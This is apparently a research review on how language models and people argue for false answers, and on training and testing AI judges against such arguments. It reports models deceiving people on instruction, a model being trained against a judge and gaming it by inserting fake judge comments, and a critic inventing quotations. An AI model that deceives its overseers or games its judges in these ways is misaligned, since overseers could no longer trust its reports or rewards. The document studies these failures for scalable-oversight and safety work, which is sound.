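A researcher can get better false arguments from the same model by asking for several and keeping the best. Khan and colleagues had models write up to 32 versions of each argument. Another model, which had seen neither the story nor the answer key, picked the version most likely to persuade a judge. For GPT-4-Turbo, the gains stopped at about 16 versions. Having the model revise its argument after criticism also helped, but less.

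More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate in this study, but that doesn't have to happen. When half of the consultants are dishonest, the judge's accuracy is (h + 1 − d)/2, where h is how often the judge believes an honest consultant and d is how often the judge believes a dishonest one. If both rates rise by the same amount, accuracy doesn't change. Accuracy falls when d rises more than h. For example, if h rises from 90% to 94% and d from 50% to 70% (invented figures), accuracy drops from 70% to 62%.

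Selection helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones. Khan and colleagues think this happened because developers had already trained the models to be helpful and honest, so the models argued well for right answers from the start and had more room to improve at arguing for wrong ones. In debates, however, the honest side gained more.

Human judges were right 78% of the time with consultants selected this way. The New York judges had been right 80% of the time with plain GPT-4 and 74% with human consultants. The judges and length limits differed, but these figures are not evidence that models had become better dishonest consultants than skilled people by early 2024.

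### A quiz with paid persuaders

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) directly compared people and models at steering others towards wrong answers. Of 1,242 people recruited online, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Of the quiz takers, 354 chatted with a human persuader during the quiz, 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 180 worked alone. Quiz takers earned bonuses for correct answers, and human persuaders earned them for getting quiz takers to choose the assigned answers.

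For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to steer the quiz taker towards the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might or might not be helpful. Some questions were ordinary trivia. Others had an invented option, as in "Did Edvard Munch paint *The Scream* or 'The Ballet of the Swan'?" The rest were forecasts, such as whether the S&P 500 would close higher on a certain day.

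For every question except the forecasts, the researchers gave Claude the correct answer, so it could lie knowingly. For forecasts, it got a recent trend and had to treat its own best guess as correct. In the prompt, the researchers told Claude that the exchange was a role-playing game its partner had consented to, that lying was fine, and that it should never reveal which side it was on.

| Persuader steering towards the wrong answer | Quiz takers who complied (%) | Wrong answers (%) | Wrong answers when working alone (%) | Added error (points) |
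|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid people | 35.4 | 37.6 | 29.8 | +7.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.7 | 44.9 | 29.8 | +15.1 |

Claude's compliance rate was 10.3 points higher than the human persuaders' (95% interval 5.9 to 14.8), or about 1.3 times as high. But people who worked alone already got 29.8% of the questions wrong. After subtracting that baseline, Claude added nearly twice as many errors as the paid persuaders did. (Compliance and wrong answers don't match exactly, possibly because of how the researchers counted forecasts and unanswered questions.)

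Claude was also better at steering people towards right answers, with 88.6% compliance against 85.1% for the human persuaders. This gap is smaller than the one for wrong answers, but that doesn't necessarily mean Claude was especially good at lying, because 85% compliance left little room for improvement.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. They didn't recruit new human persuaders, so they compared DeepSeek with those from the first experiment on the questions both experiments shared. DeepSeek got 34.7% compliance when it argued for wrong answers, compared with 28.2% for people, but did no better than people when it argued for right ones. Across all the questions in the second experiment, errors rose by 17.5 points, from 24.7% for people working alone to 42.2% with a deceptive DeepSeek.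 This doesn't show that DeepSeek is better than Claude at misleading people, because the two were tested on different sets of questions.

### How the advantage wore off

Claude's overall compliance rate started about 13 points above the human persuaders' and dropped by about one point with each question, while theirs stayed flat. Most of the drop came when Claude argued for wrong answers, where compliance fell by 1.6 points per question. If it fell linearly around its 45.7% average, Claude misled people about 53% of the time on the first question and 39% on the tenth, not far above the human average of 35%.

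Quiz takers seem to have learned to distrust Claude. When they had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, their later compliance fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. The model will therefore look more deceptive in a study where each judge meets it once than in one where judges meet it repeatedly.

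Liu and colleagues also looked for features of Claude's writing that might explain its success. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while people wrote 14, and it used more emphatic words such as "absolutely" and "definitely". When the researchers tested five features together, only emphatic words explained a statistically significant part of Claude's advantage, about 1.4 of 7.9 points. The estimate for length was larger, at 4.8 points, but so uncertain (−1.4 to 10.9) that the true effect could be zero. The data therefore don't rule out that length mattered more than emphatic words.

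The human consultants in New York were mostly experienced debaters with room for long answers, while the quiz persuaders were online workers in a quick chat who wrote only fourteen words per question. Part of the reversal between 2023 and 2025 comes from comparing models with less skilled people.

### Debating champions and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested models against much stronger human persuaders. Their experiments, first published in June 2026, covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with a non-political chat, and how much further the AI models moved it.

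| Human persuaders | Pay | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | £24 an hour, about £8 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, about £8.50 per conversation, same prizes | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | £30 an hour, about £10 per conversation, same prizes | 9.7 | 4.1 |
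| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, same prizes | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The bonus per conversation depended on how persuasive the person was relative to the AI. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. For the coaching, they spent another eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their past conversations. None of the 275 people in the first four rows had an estimated effect above the AI average.

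Much of the AI models' lead came from speed and length. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly human length and speed, the lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

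Across the groups, persuaders who made more claims moved opinion further, and accurate claims didn't work noticeably better than inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had made things up. The AI models used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders here, which counts against confident wording as a general explanation for Claude's success in the quiz.

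Debate studies usually give both sides the same length limit, and under that limit a model loses much of its advantage over the champions. The chat software also stopped people from pasting prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, which the researchers acknowledge may have slowed them down.

More importantly, nobody in these experiments had to defend an answer that an answer key marked as false. The debaters picked policy positions they expected to argue well, and a persuader could succeed with honest arguments. The fourth experiment also tested persuasion rather than deception. People could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and compared with a neutral chat, Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers increased it by about 7 pence. The results are good evidence that current models argue better than skilled people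 in live text chats, but much weaker evidence about who would be better at hiding a damaging passage from a suspicious judge.

### Models that switch sides

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked models to defend falsehoods but had no human persuaders for comparison. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model told to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

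Ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points out of 100 when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. A version with its safeguards removed changed belief by about as much in both directions, so the safeguards barely limited how persuasive the model was. The researchers allowed all the newer models in the fourth experiment to invent evidence, and those models differed far more from each other.

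| Model told to argue for the theory | Tried to do so (%) | Claims rated false (%) | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97 | 40.7 | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94 | 82.1 | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88 | 88.6 | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21 | 3.6 | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 refused in about 16% of conversations and argued *against* the theory in 62%. The second behaviour is worse for someone collecting false arguments, because an argument for the wrong side is harder to spot than a refusal. If researchers labelled 100 of these conversations by the instructions they gave the model, about 62 of their "false" examples would be defending the truth. A person or another model has to check which side each argument supports.

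The three models that complied also show that more false claims don't necessarily make a false argument more effective. Claude Opus 4.6 made the smallest share of false claims and had the largest effect, although the differences between the three models are uncertain.

Costello and colleagues also tried telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its effect when promoting a theory fell to 4.6 points, partly because it stopped promoting the theory in about 15% of conversations. When it did promote the theory, it kept about 64% of its usual effect, mostly by selecting and arranging true facts. Researchers could use this instruction to collect misleading arguments that would pass a sentence-by-sentence fact-check.

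### Conceding, drifting and arguing against a belief

Earlier models had a cruder version of the same problem. Khan and colleagues found that their debaters and consultants often conceded when they had to defend the wrong answer. Rewriting the prompts helped, and so did choosing distractors plausible enough for the model to defend.

Mathematics leaves less room for ambiguity, and in 2024 tests on abstract algebra, GPT-4 by default conceded that the answer it was arguing for was wrong, even when its instructions forbade this. It almost stopped conceding when it was prompted first to identify a mistake that could lead to the wrong answer, and then to write a full solution containing that mistake in the style of a confident student. The result is more like a solution with a deliberate error than a lie told under questioning.

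A model can also blur its position without conceding. In the 2026 study with human judges, Carro and colleagues worried that two debaters trained to be truthful would end up arguing for the same view in different words, so they required each debater to argue from a broader stance. To defend a false claim about American policy on supersonic aircraft, for example, the debater had to argue in line with the view that such aircraft had never existed. This keeps the two positions distinct, but it may also commit the debater defending the false claim to a view that is easier to doubt than the claim itself.

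Some evidence suggests that models argue less persuasively for positions they don't hold. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested four models on moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They asked each question five times, then reworded it, and kept the 145 questions on which every model's view stayed the same after the rewording. All four models were more persuasive in debates when they argued for the view they had given. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without being told which ones matched the writing model's view, it tended to pick those that went against that view, and rated them clearer and more relevant.

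The judge's own opinions could explain this odd combination. The judge was another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it usually chose the same side of a question no matter which debater argued for it (84.5% agreement across repeated debates). If models from different developers tend to share moral views, the side a debater believes is usually also the side the judge favours. The debater would win more often on that side even if it argued no better. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs mattered a lot. A cleaner test would use questions about a text the judge can't see, so that it starts with no opinion.

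The procedure for measuring beliefs is still worth using. Before assigning false answers, a researcher can ask the model each question several times in different words and keep only the questions it reliably gets right. Giving the model the answer key, as in the quiz, is simpler. Either method gives the researcher better grounds for calling the result knowing deception than assuming the model knows the answers because it is generally capable.

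### Dividing the work

Short written arguments from people are not very expensive. The freelancers in the single-turn study earned about $25 per story for roughly 14 arguments, or about $1.80 each. Live argument by skilled people costs far more. Each conversation with an elite debater cost about £30, based on the pay, preparation time, bonuses and prizes that Hackenburg and colleagues report, and not counting time spent waiting for a partner. A model would save most of that, but human judges would cost the same, and checking for arguments that switched sides would add a cost.

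People probably still provide more variety per argument. When Liu and colleagues had a model count repetitive turns of phrase and rhetorical habits, it found 3.1 per conversation for people, 5.3 for Claude and 5.7 for DeepSeek. In their example chats, one person arguing that Darwin's ship was not the *Beagle* said it was the *Terrier*, named after the boat builder's favourite breed of dog, and claimed to have read the captain's letters. Claude swapped the *Beagle* with Captain Cook's *Endeavour*. Claude's lie is arguably better, because the *Endeavour* was also a real ship, but I'd want a judge to have seen both kinds.

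Researchers can get some of this variety by using several models and prompts. They would probably reduce it again if they always kept the version that one model rates most persuasive.

Whether people or models write more realistic false arguments depends on what the arguments are for. If the aim is to prepare a judge for AI advocates, a person's arguments are only a substitute for a model's. But a model prompted to lie as part of a game may not lie like one that learned during training which falsehoods its judge rewards. People have a real motive when their pay depends on success, they don't start refusing when a developer changes a model's safety training, and they can look for weaknesses in the rules that nobody thought to put in a prompt. For example, a person arguing both sides of a physics puzzle encountered obfuscated arguments.

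A sensible division is to have several current models write most of the false arguments and pay a smaller number of skilled people to write about the same questions. Both should know the correct answer and have the same length limits. Both should also argue for the true side, or else a judge could learn to recognize the author instead of the falsehood. Researchers could then compare how much each source's arguments increase judges' errors, without telling the judges who wrote what. None of the experiments above did this with skilled people, current models and answers known to be false, so it's unclear how much the human arguments would add. If they mislead judges who have learned to resist the models' arguments, they are worth the extra money.

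Collectors also have to decide what to release. Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 example conversations, partly because transcripts marked with how far each one moved opinion could be used to train more persuasive models. False arguments labelled by how many people they fooled could be used the same way. The people who were fooled also need a correction. After Costello and colleagues told participants that the model had misled them and had it rebut its own false claims, belief in the theories fell below its starting level.

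## Using the arguments to train and test AI judges

Developers can train an AI judge on part of a collection of false arguments so that it learns to resist them. They can then use the rest to measure how often the judge still accepts a wrong answer. Both uses depend on accurate labels. A judge can also do well on the test without weighing the arguments, and ruling this out takes more care than collecting the arguments.

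### What to record for each argument

Some information is easy to collect during a debate but impossible to reconstruct later. Michael and colleagues recorded the judge's probabilities before the debate and after every round, and had everyone fill in a feedback form at the end. The table lists what the makers of an AI judge would need.

| Item | Use |
|---|---|
| The question, both answers, the key, and how many careful readers agreed with the key | Telling the judge's mistakes from mistakes in the key |
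| The advocate's private probability for the assigned answer, before and after arguing | Separating lies from honest mistakes |
| A code for the writer (or the model and prompt), and what the pay depended on | Splitting the data and comparing sources |
| Tactics, chosen from a fixed list | Finding out which tactics the judge misses |
| Passages the advocate withheld or cut short | Checking whether the judge notices what is missing |
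| The judge's probabilities before the arguments and after each round | Measuring added error, and finding the speech that caused it |
| The order and length of the speeches, and the number of quotations | Testing for shortcuts |

The advocate should record which tactics they used and which passages they withheld straight after the debate, while they remember them. A second person should label a sample independently. If two people can't agree on which tactic an argument uses, the judge's error rate for that tactic means little. The AI judge should see only the question, the answers and the speeches.

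### The right answer or the human verdict

An AI judge can be trained to predict either the answer in the answer key or the answer a human judge chose. If the AI judge will supply rewards, it should learn from the key. Human judges in the single-turn study by Parrish and colleagues were wrong about 28% of the time, so an AI judge that predicted their verdicts perfectly would be wrong just as often, and on exactly the arguments that fool people. A model trained on that judge's rewards would learn to write more of those arguments.

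The verdicts are still worth keeping because a separate model that predicts them could search thousands of new arguments for the ones most likely to fool a person. Researchers could then test the judge on those arguments.

Agreement with people is also a poor measure of whether an AI judge can find the truth. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 models' ratings of 631 debate speeches, on a scale of 1 to 5, with ratings from 15 people per speech. Some models agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. But the raters judged whether each text was a good opening speech for its side, and a speech can be excellent even when it argues for a false answer.

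When training on the key, researchers can score the judge by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer the key marks as right. Classifiers are usually trained this way, and Michael and colleagues scored people by the same rule, with an added penalty for extra rounds. Under this rule, a judge that is confident of the true answer gets a very low score when the key wrongly marks that answer as false. Enough such cases would teach the judge to hedge on everything, so researchers should remove questions whose keyed answer is doubtful before training.

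### Keeping writers and questions apart

A judge can learn the answers for a story if arguments about it appear in both the training and the test data, and it can learn how a particular writer lies if that writer appears in both. People who study fake reviews sometimes want a program to learn a writer's habits. For *Detecting Sockpuppets in Deceptive Opinion Spam* (2017), each paid writer produced 24 fake reviews on each of three subjects, so that programs could learn to recognise one person behind several accounts. A debate study with a dozen writers and hundreds of arguments also has many texts by the same people, so a judge could learn to recognise them even if nobody intends it to.

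A strict test therefore uses new stories and new writers, which can waste a lot of data. Suppose 20 people each write about the same 30 stories, and the researchers set aside four writers and six stories. Only 4% of the arguments come from a new writer on a new story, and 64% are available for training. The other 32% pair a new writer with an old story or an old writer with a new story. Researchers can still use these to check whether the judge has more trouble with unfamiliar writers or with unfamiliar stories.

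Researchers can avoid most of the waste by deciding in advance who writes about which stories. If four people write only about the six test stories and the other 16 write only about the remaining 24, every argument is usable.

### Right for the wrong reason

A judge may already know the answer, which can be tested by asking the same question without the arguments. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% before reading debates about science and technology to 79% afterward, while people's rose from 41% to 58%. The model's higher score after the debates therefore doesn't show that it is a better judge of arguments.

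Keeping only the questions that the judge gets wrong without the arguments creates a false improvement. A judge that guesses at random between two answers gets about half of the questions wrong. If researchers keep those and ask them again with the arguments, it will get about half of them right even if the arguments are worthless. Researchers who filter this way need to ask each question several times in different words, then once more without arguments as a control. Using unpublished stories is safer.

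Another possibility is that the judge recognises something in how false arguments are written. To check, researchers can train a simple word-counting program on the arguments alone, without the question or the story, and test whether it can pick out false arguments by writers it hasn't seen. If it does better than chance, the judge could be relying on similar cues. People who lie on request may well use more superlatives, for example, but a model training against the judge could easily stop using them.

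AI judges also seem to respond to who or what wrote a text. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the models that Sternlicht and colleagues tested, rated speeches by human experts about 4 out of 5, as people did. It rated speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, about 1.5, almost two points lower than people did. The model may just have been stricter about bad speeches. But if people wrote the true arguments in a collection and a model wrote the false ones, a judge that marks down text written by models would seem very good at detecting lies.

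Having the same two advocates argue a question twice, swapping answers the second time, tests whether a judge favors the better writer. A judge that always believes the better writer will be right exactly once in each pair of debates. This is easy when the advocates are models, because they don't remember the first debate. Human advocates would have to switch roles on a different question because they do remember it.

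The crudest check for length is to count how often the longer argument is the right one. If it is right 60% of the time, a judge can learn to pick the longer argument. A better test is to change only the length, as Liu and colleagues did with rhetorical tricks in their detective debates. They rewrote one side's speeches and left the opponent's unchanged, and they did this equally often for the true side and the false side. As an invented example, suppose a judge is right 70% of the time when both sides are equally long, 80% when the true side is longer and 60% when the false side is longer. Lengthening a side then makes the judge ten points more likely to choose it, whether or not it is true. Researchers who lengthened only the true side would have reported this as a ten-point gain in accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, padding moved human verdicts by an estimated 11.1 points, more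 than any other trick, though none of the four tricks had a statistically significant effect on its own.

Each AI judge also needs to be run on every debate with the speeches in both orders. Carro and colleagues did this, which turned 100 debates into 200.

A judge may just agree with whoever is speaking. If a lone advocate is right 80% of the time, a judge that accepts everything is also right 80% of the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* therefore reports macro-F1, which averages how well the judge does on right answers and on wrong ones. That judge would score only 0.44 out of 1.

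Researchers can also report judges' errors separately for consultants who defend the right answer and those who defend the wrong one. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* gives enough detail to do this for its human judges. Their overall error rate barely changed after consultancy, but errors rose from 39% to 63% when the consultant defended the wrong answer and fell from 38% to 16% when the consultant defended the right one. An AI judge with the same overall result could be just as easy to mislead.

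### The warning from fake hotel reviews

A judge can pass all of these tests and still fail on lies from a different source, as researchers who study fake reviews found more than ten years ago.

In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) paid 400 people on Mechanical Turk $1 each to write a fake review of a Chicago hotel. The writers had to imagine that they worked in the hotel's marketing department and their boss wanted a glowing review that sounded like a customer's. The researchers compared these with 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same 20 hotels. Three students who judged whether each of 160 reviews was fake were right between 53% and 62% of the time. A program that mainly counted words and pairs of words was right 89.8% of the time.

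The researchers let each person write only one fake review, chose genuine reviews with a similar spread of lengths, and tested the program only on hotels it hadn't trained on. But all the fake reviews came from Mechanical Turk and all the genuine ones from TripAdvisor, so the program may have learned to tell the two groups of writers apart.

Two years later, *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?* (Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2013) repeated the original experiment and got almost the same result. It then tried the method on reviews that Yelp had filtered out as suspicious.

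| Training data | Test data | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Paid fakes and TripAdvisor reviews | The same sources | 88.8 |
| Filtered and unfiltered Yelp hotel reviews | The same source | 67.6 |
| Paid fakes and genuine reviews | Yelp hotel reviews | 53–55 |

Guessing would give 50%. The program that had learned from paid fakes caught only about a third of the reviews that Yelp had filtered.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the difference to motive. The paid writers earned a dollar whether or not anyone believed them, and most probably knew little about the hotels. Their vocabulary differed from that of genuine reviews in many small ways. People who fake reviews for a business know the business and profit if readers believe them. The filtered reviews used mostly the same words as genuine ones but overused a few, such as "us", "price", "feel" and "nice".

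The labels are a weak point in this explanation. Nobody knows which Yelp reviews were really fake, and the filter must have removed some honest reviews and missed some fake ones. Random mistakes of this kind can't explain the result. To pull a 90% accurate program down to 53%, about 46% of the labels would have to be wrong. Even a perfect detector would then appear to be right only 54% of the time, but a program trained on Yelp's own labels reached 68%. Systematic mistakes are harder to rule out. Adding features of reviewers' behaviour, such as how many reviews they posted in a day, raised accuracy to about 86%. Mukherjee and colleagues suspect that Yelp's filter uses similar information, so the program may partly have learned to imitate the filter.

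Paid advocates in debate studies fall between these two groups. They have read the story, and many earn more if the judge believes them, so their lies should be more convincing than fake hotel reviews written for a dollar each. But they usually get one attempt, while a model in training gets thousands against the same judge and keeps whatever works. A judge that rejects the advocates' false arguments may still accept the model's, so at least one test set should come from a source with a different motive from the source of the training data.

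### What AI judges gain from debate

Debates can help people without helping an AI judge. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides and compared answers before and after the debate.

| Judge | Right before debate (%) | Right after debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
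| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4* |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5* |

\* Statistically significant change.

Most of the AI judges could already answer correctly without the debates, so they had little room to improve. Gemma, a small open model, was no more accurate than chance after the debates, so it lost whatever accuracy above chance it had before.

The researchers also tried to make the models start out wrong by instructing them to hold a false general belief about the topic. Under that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers told each model to answer from the assigned point of view but to change its mind if the reasons were strong enough, so a model that stayed wrong may have been following instructions. By contrast, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment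 of Controversial Claims*, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 69.8% for the same kind of judge without a role.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers a partial explanation for the mixed results. In its experiments, one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, another criticised or endorsed it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. Adding the critic improved macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points over consultancy for three of five pairs of models, and made no difference for the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but both conditions are easy to check before anyone builds a training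 system around a judge.

Where the critic helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions. This matters more for training than a similar gain on right solutions, because a judge that accepts a wrong solution rewards the model for producing it. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and later rounds added little.

Using several AI judges instead of one improves accuracy very little. *SLMJury* (2026) tried every panel of three from its five best judges, and the best panel was right 89.61% of the time, against 89.55% for the best single judge. The judges mostly made the same mistakes. If K judges have equal error rates and their errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is (1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K times that of one judge. Three judges cut the variance to 33% of one judge's if their errors are independent, but only to 87% if the correlation is 0.8.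 At that correlation, seven judges cut it to 83%. Carro and colleagues also found no reliable gain from using seven AI judges instead of three. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven judges drawn from different models and given different personas. In panels made up of a single model, minority judges gave in to the majority more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

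### When a model trains against the judge

A judge's error rate on a fixed set of arguments describes its performance before anyone has tried to exploit it. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) measured how much that rate can change. He trained small models on school mathematics problems and rewarded them when an AI judge, which had no access to the correct answers, rated a solution as correct. The table shows results for the smaller of his two models. At the start, he set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions.

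| Judge | Wrong solutions accepted at the start (%) | Wrong solutions accepted late in training (%) | Model's accuracy, start to end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 43 | 99 | 33 to 2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45 | 99 | 33 to 9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27 | 86 | 33 to 25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16 | 47 | 33 to 33 |

Tests on ordinary wrong solutions would have suggested that the 7B judge accepts about one in six, but late in training it accepted almost half. When Wang trained the same model by rewarding correct answers directly, it ended at 32%, so the weaker judges, not the training method, caused the collapse.

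Judges that were better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones at the start generally held up better, so the fixed test is still worth running. But the wrong solutions that judges accepted weren't obviously strange. The 7B judge accepted one in which every step was correct except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

More capable models also find cruder methods. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the model trained without a critic started adding fake comments from the judge or a critic to its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the model didn't pick up these habits, and its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the reward was based on the correct answers.

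Adding a critic gives the judge a second model that may mislead it. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, on easier problems, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

The judge may limit how well a critic learns. When Kenton and colleagues showed a critic the correct answers during training, it learned to classify solutions accurately. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. That is a reason to train the judge, but both they and Wang kept it fixed, so their results don't show whether practice on collected false arguments would have protected it.

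Such experiments also produce the test material that the Yelp result shows is needed. Wrong solutions that earn a high reward survive because they fool a judge, just as profitable fake reviews survive because they fool readers. Developers can save these solutions and test the next judge on them, but they shouldn't label them as lies. The model that added up 31 may simply have made a mistake that training never corrected.

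Telling a model to lie during training doesn't reliably make it lie either. Kenton and colleagues instructed a model to give wrong answers, but it learned to ignore the instruction because it received more reward for solving the problems.

### People arguing with an AI judge

Nobody seems to have published a study in which people argue for false answers to an AI judge. In the quiz experiment from *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, people earned money for defending wrong answers to other people. The nearest match is *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), where a model defends a known falsehood and another model judges. Both sides have the same word limit and appear in random order, but the false side tries to persuade while its opponent is instructed to explain the facts neutrally. This puts the correct answer at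 a greater disadvantage than in a debate where both sides try to persuade.

The missing experiment would be cheap, because an AI judge is available at any time and can answer as often as needed. Researchers could pay people each time they get the judge to accept a false answer, and let them revise their arguments and try again. They would have to record every attempt, because a collection of successes alone would make the judge look easier to fool than it is. An argument that works 5% of the time has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries. Testing the successful arguments on a different judge would show whether people had found a general weakness or a quirk of one model.

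### How many arguments a test needs

Suppose a team wants to measure, to within five percentage points, how often an AI judge accepts the false answer in a written debate. If the true rate is p and the team tests n independent debates, the 95% interval extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side of the estimate. Setting this margin to 0.05 gives n = 1,537 × p(1 − p), or 246 debates for a judge that is wrong 20% of the time.

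Debates about the same story aren't independent, because a judge that misunderstands the story may get several of them wrong. With m debates per story and a correlation of ρ between the judge's errors on them, the team needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many debates as it would if they were independent. The freelancers in the single-turn study wrote roughly seven false arguments per story. With m = 7 and ρ = 0.1, which is only a guess, the team needs 1.6 times as many. The costs below assume one argument for each side, at about $1.80 per argument as in that study.

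| Judge's error rate | Independent debates | Debates, at seven per story | Cost of writing the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 139 | 222 | $800 |
| 20% | 246 | 394 | $1,420 |
| 50% | 385 | 615 | $2,210 |

A team that doesn't know the error rate in advance should plan for the bottom row. Writing won't take long if the task is simple, since Ott and colleagues collected their 400 reviews in about two weeks. The AI judge costs little. Human judges for the 394 debates in the middle row would add about $1,930 at the rate Liu and colleagues paid, $4.50 for 15 minutes plus $0.50 for a right answer. That many live conversations with elite debaters, at about £30 each, would cost nearly £12,000.

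Asking the judge about the same debate ten times takes very little compute, but it only averages out the judge's randomness, so it doesn't replace new debates. Neither repeated questions nor new debates will correct errors in the answer key.

Measuring how much error the arguments add takes a few more debates, but it is easier with an AI judge than a human one, because the AI can answer the same question with and without the arguments and have no memory of its first attempt. Suppose the judge is wrong on 10% of questions without the arguments and 20% with them, because the arguments mislead it on 14% and correct it on 4%. The team then needs 262 independent questions to measure the ten-point difference to within five points. If it used different questions with and without the arguments, it would need 385 for each condition.

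The team needs many more debates if it wants to measure the judge's error rate for each tactic as well as overall. With four tactics, measuring each rate to within five percentage points takes about 246 independent debates per tactic, or 984 in all. The team could use the single-turn study's 1,472 false arguments, which are public and free, provided the judge doesn't already know the answers.
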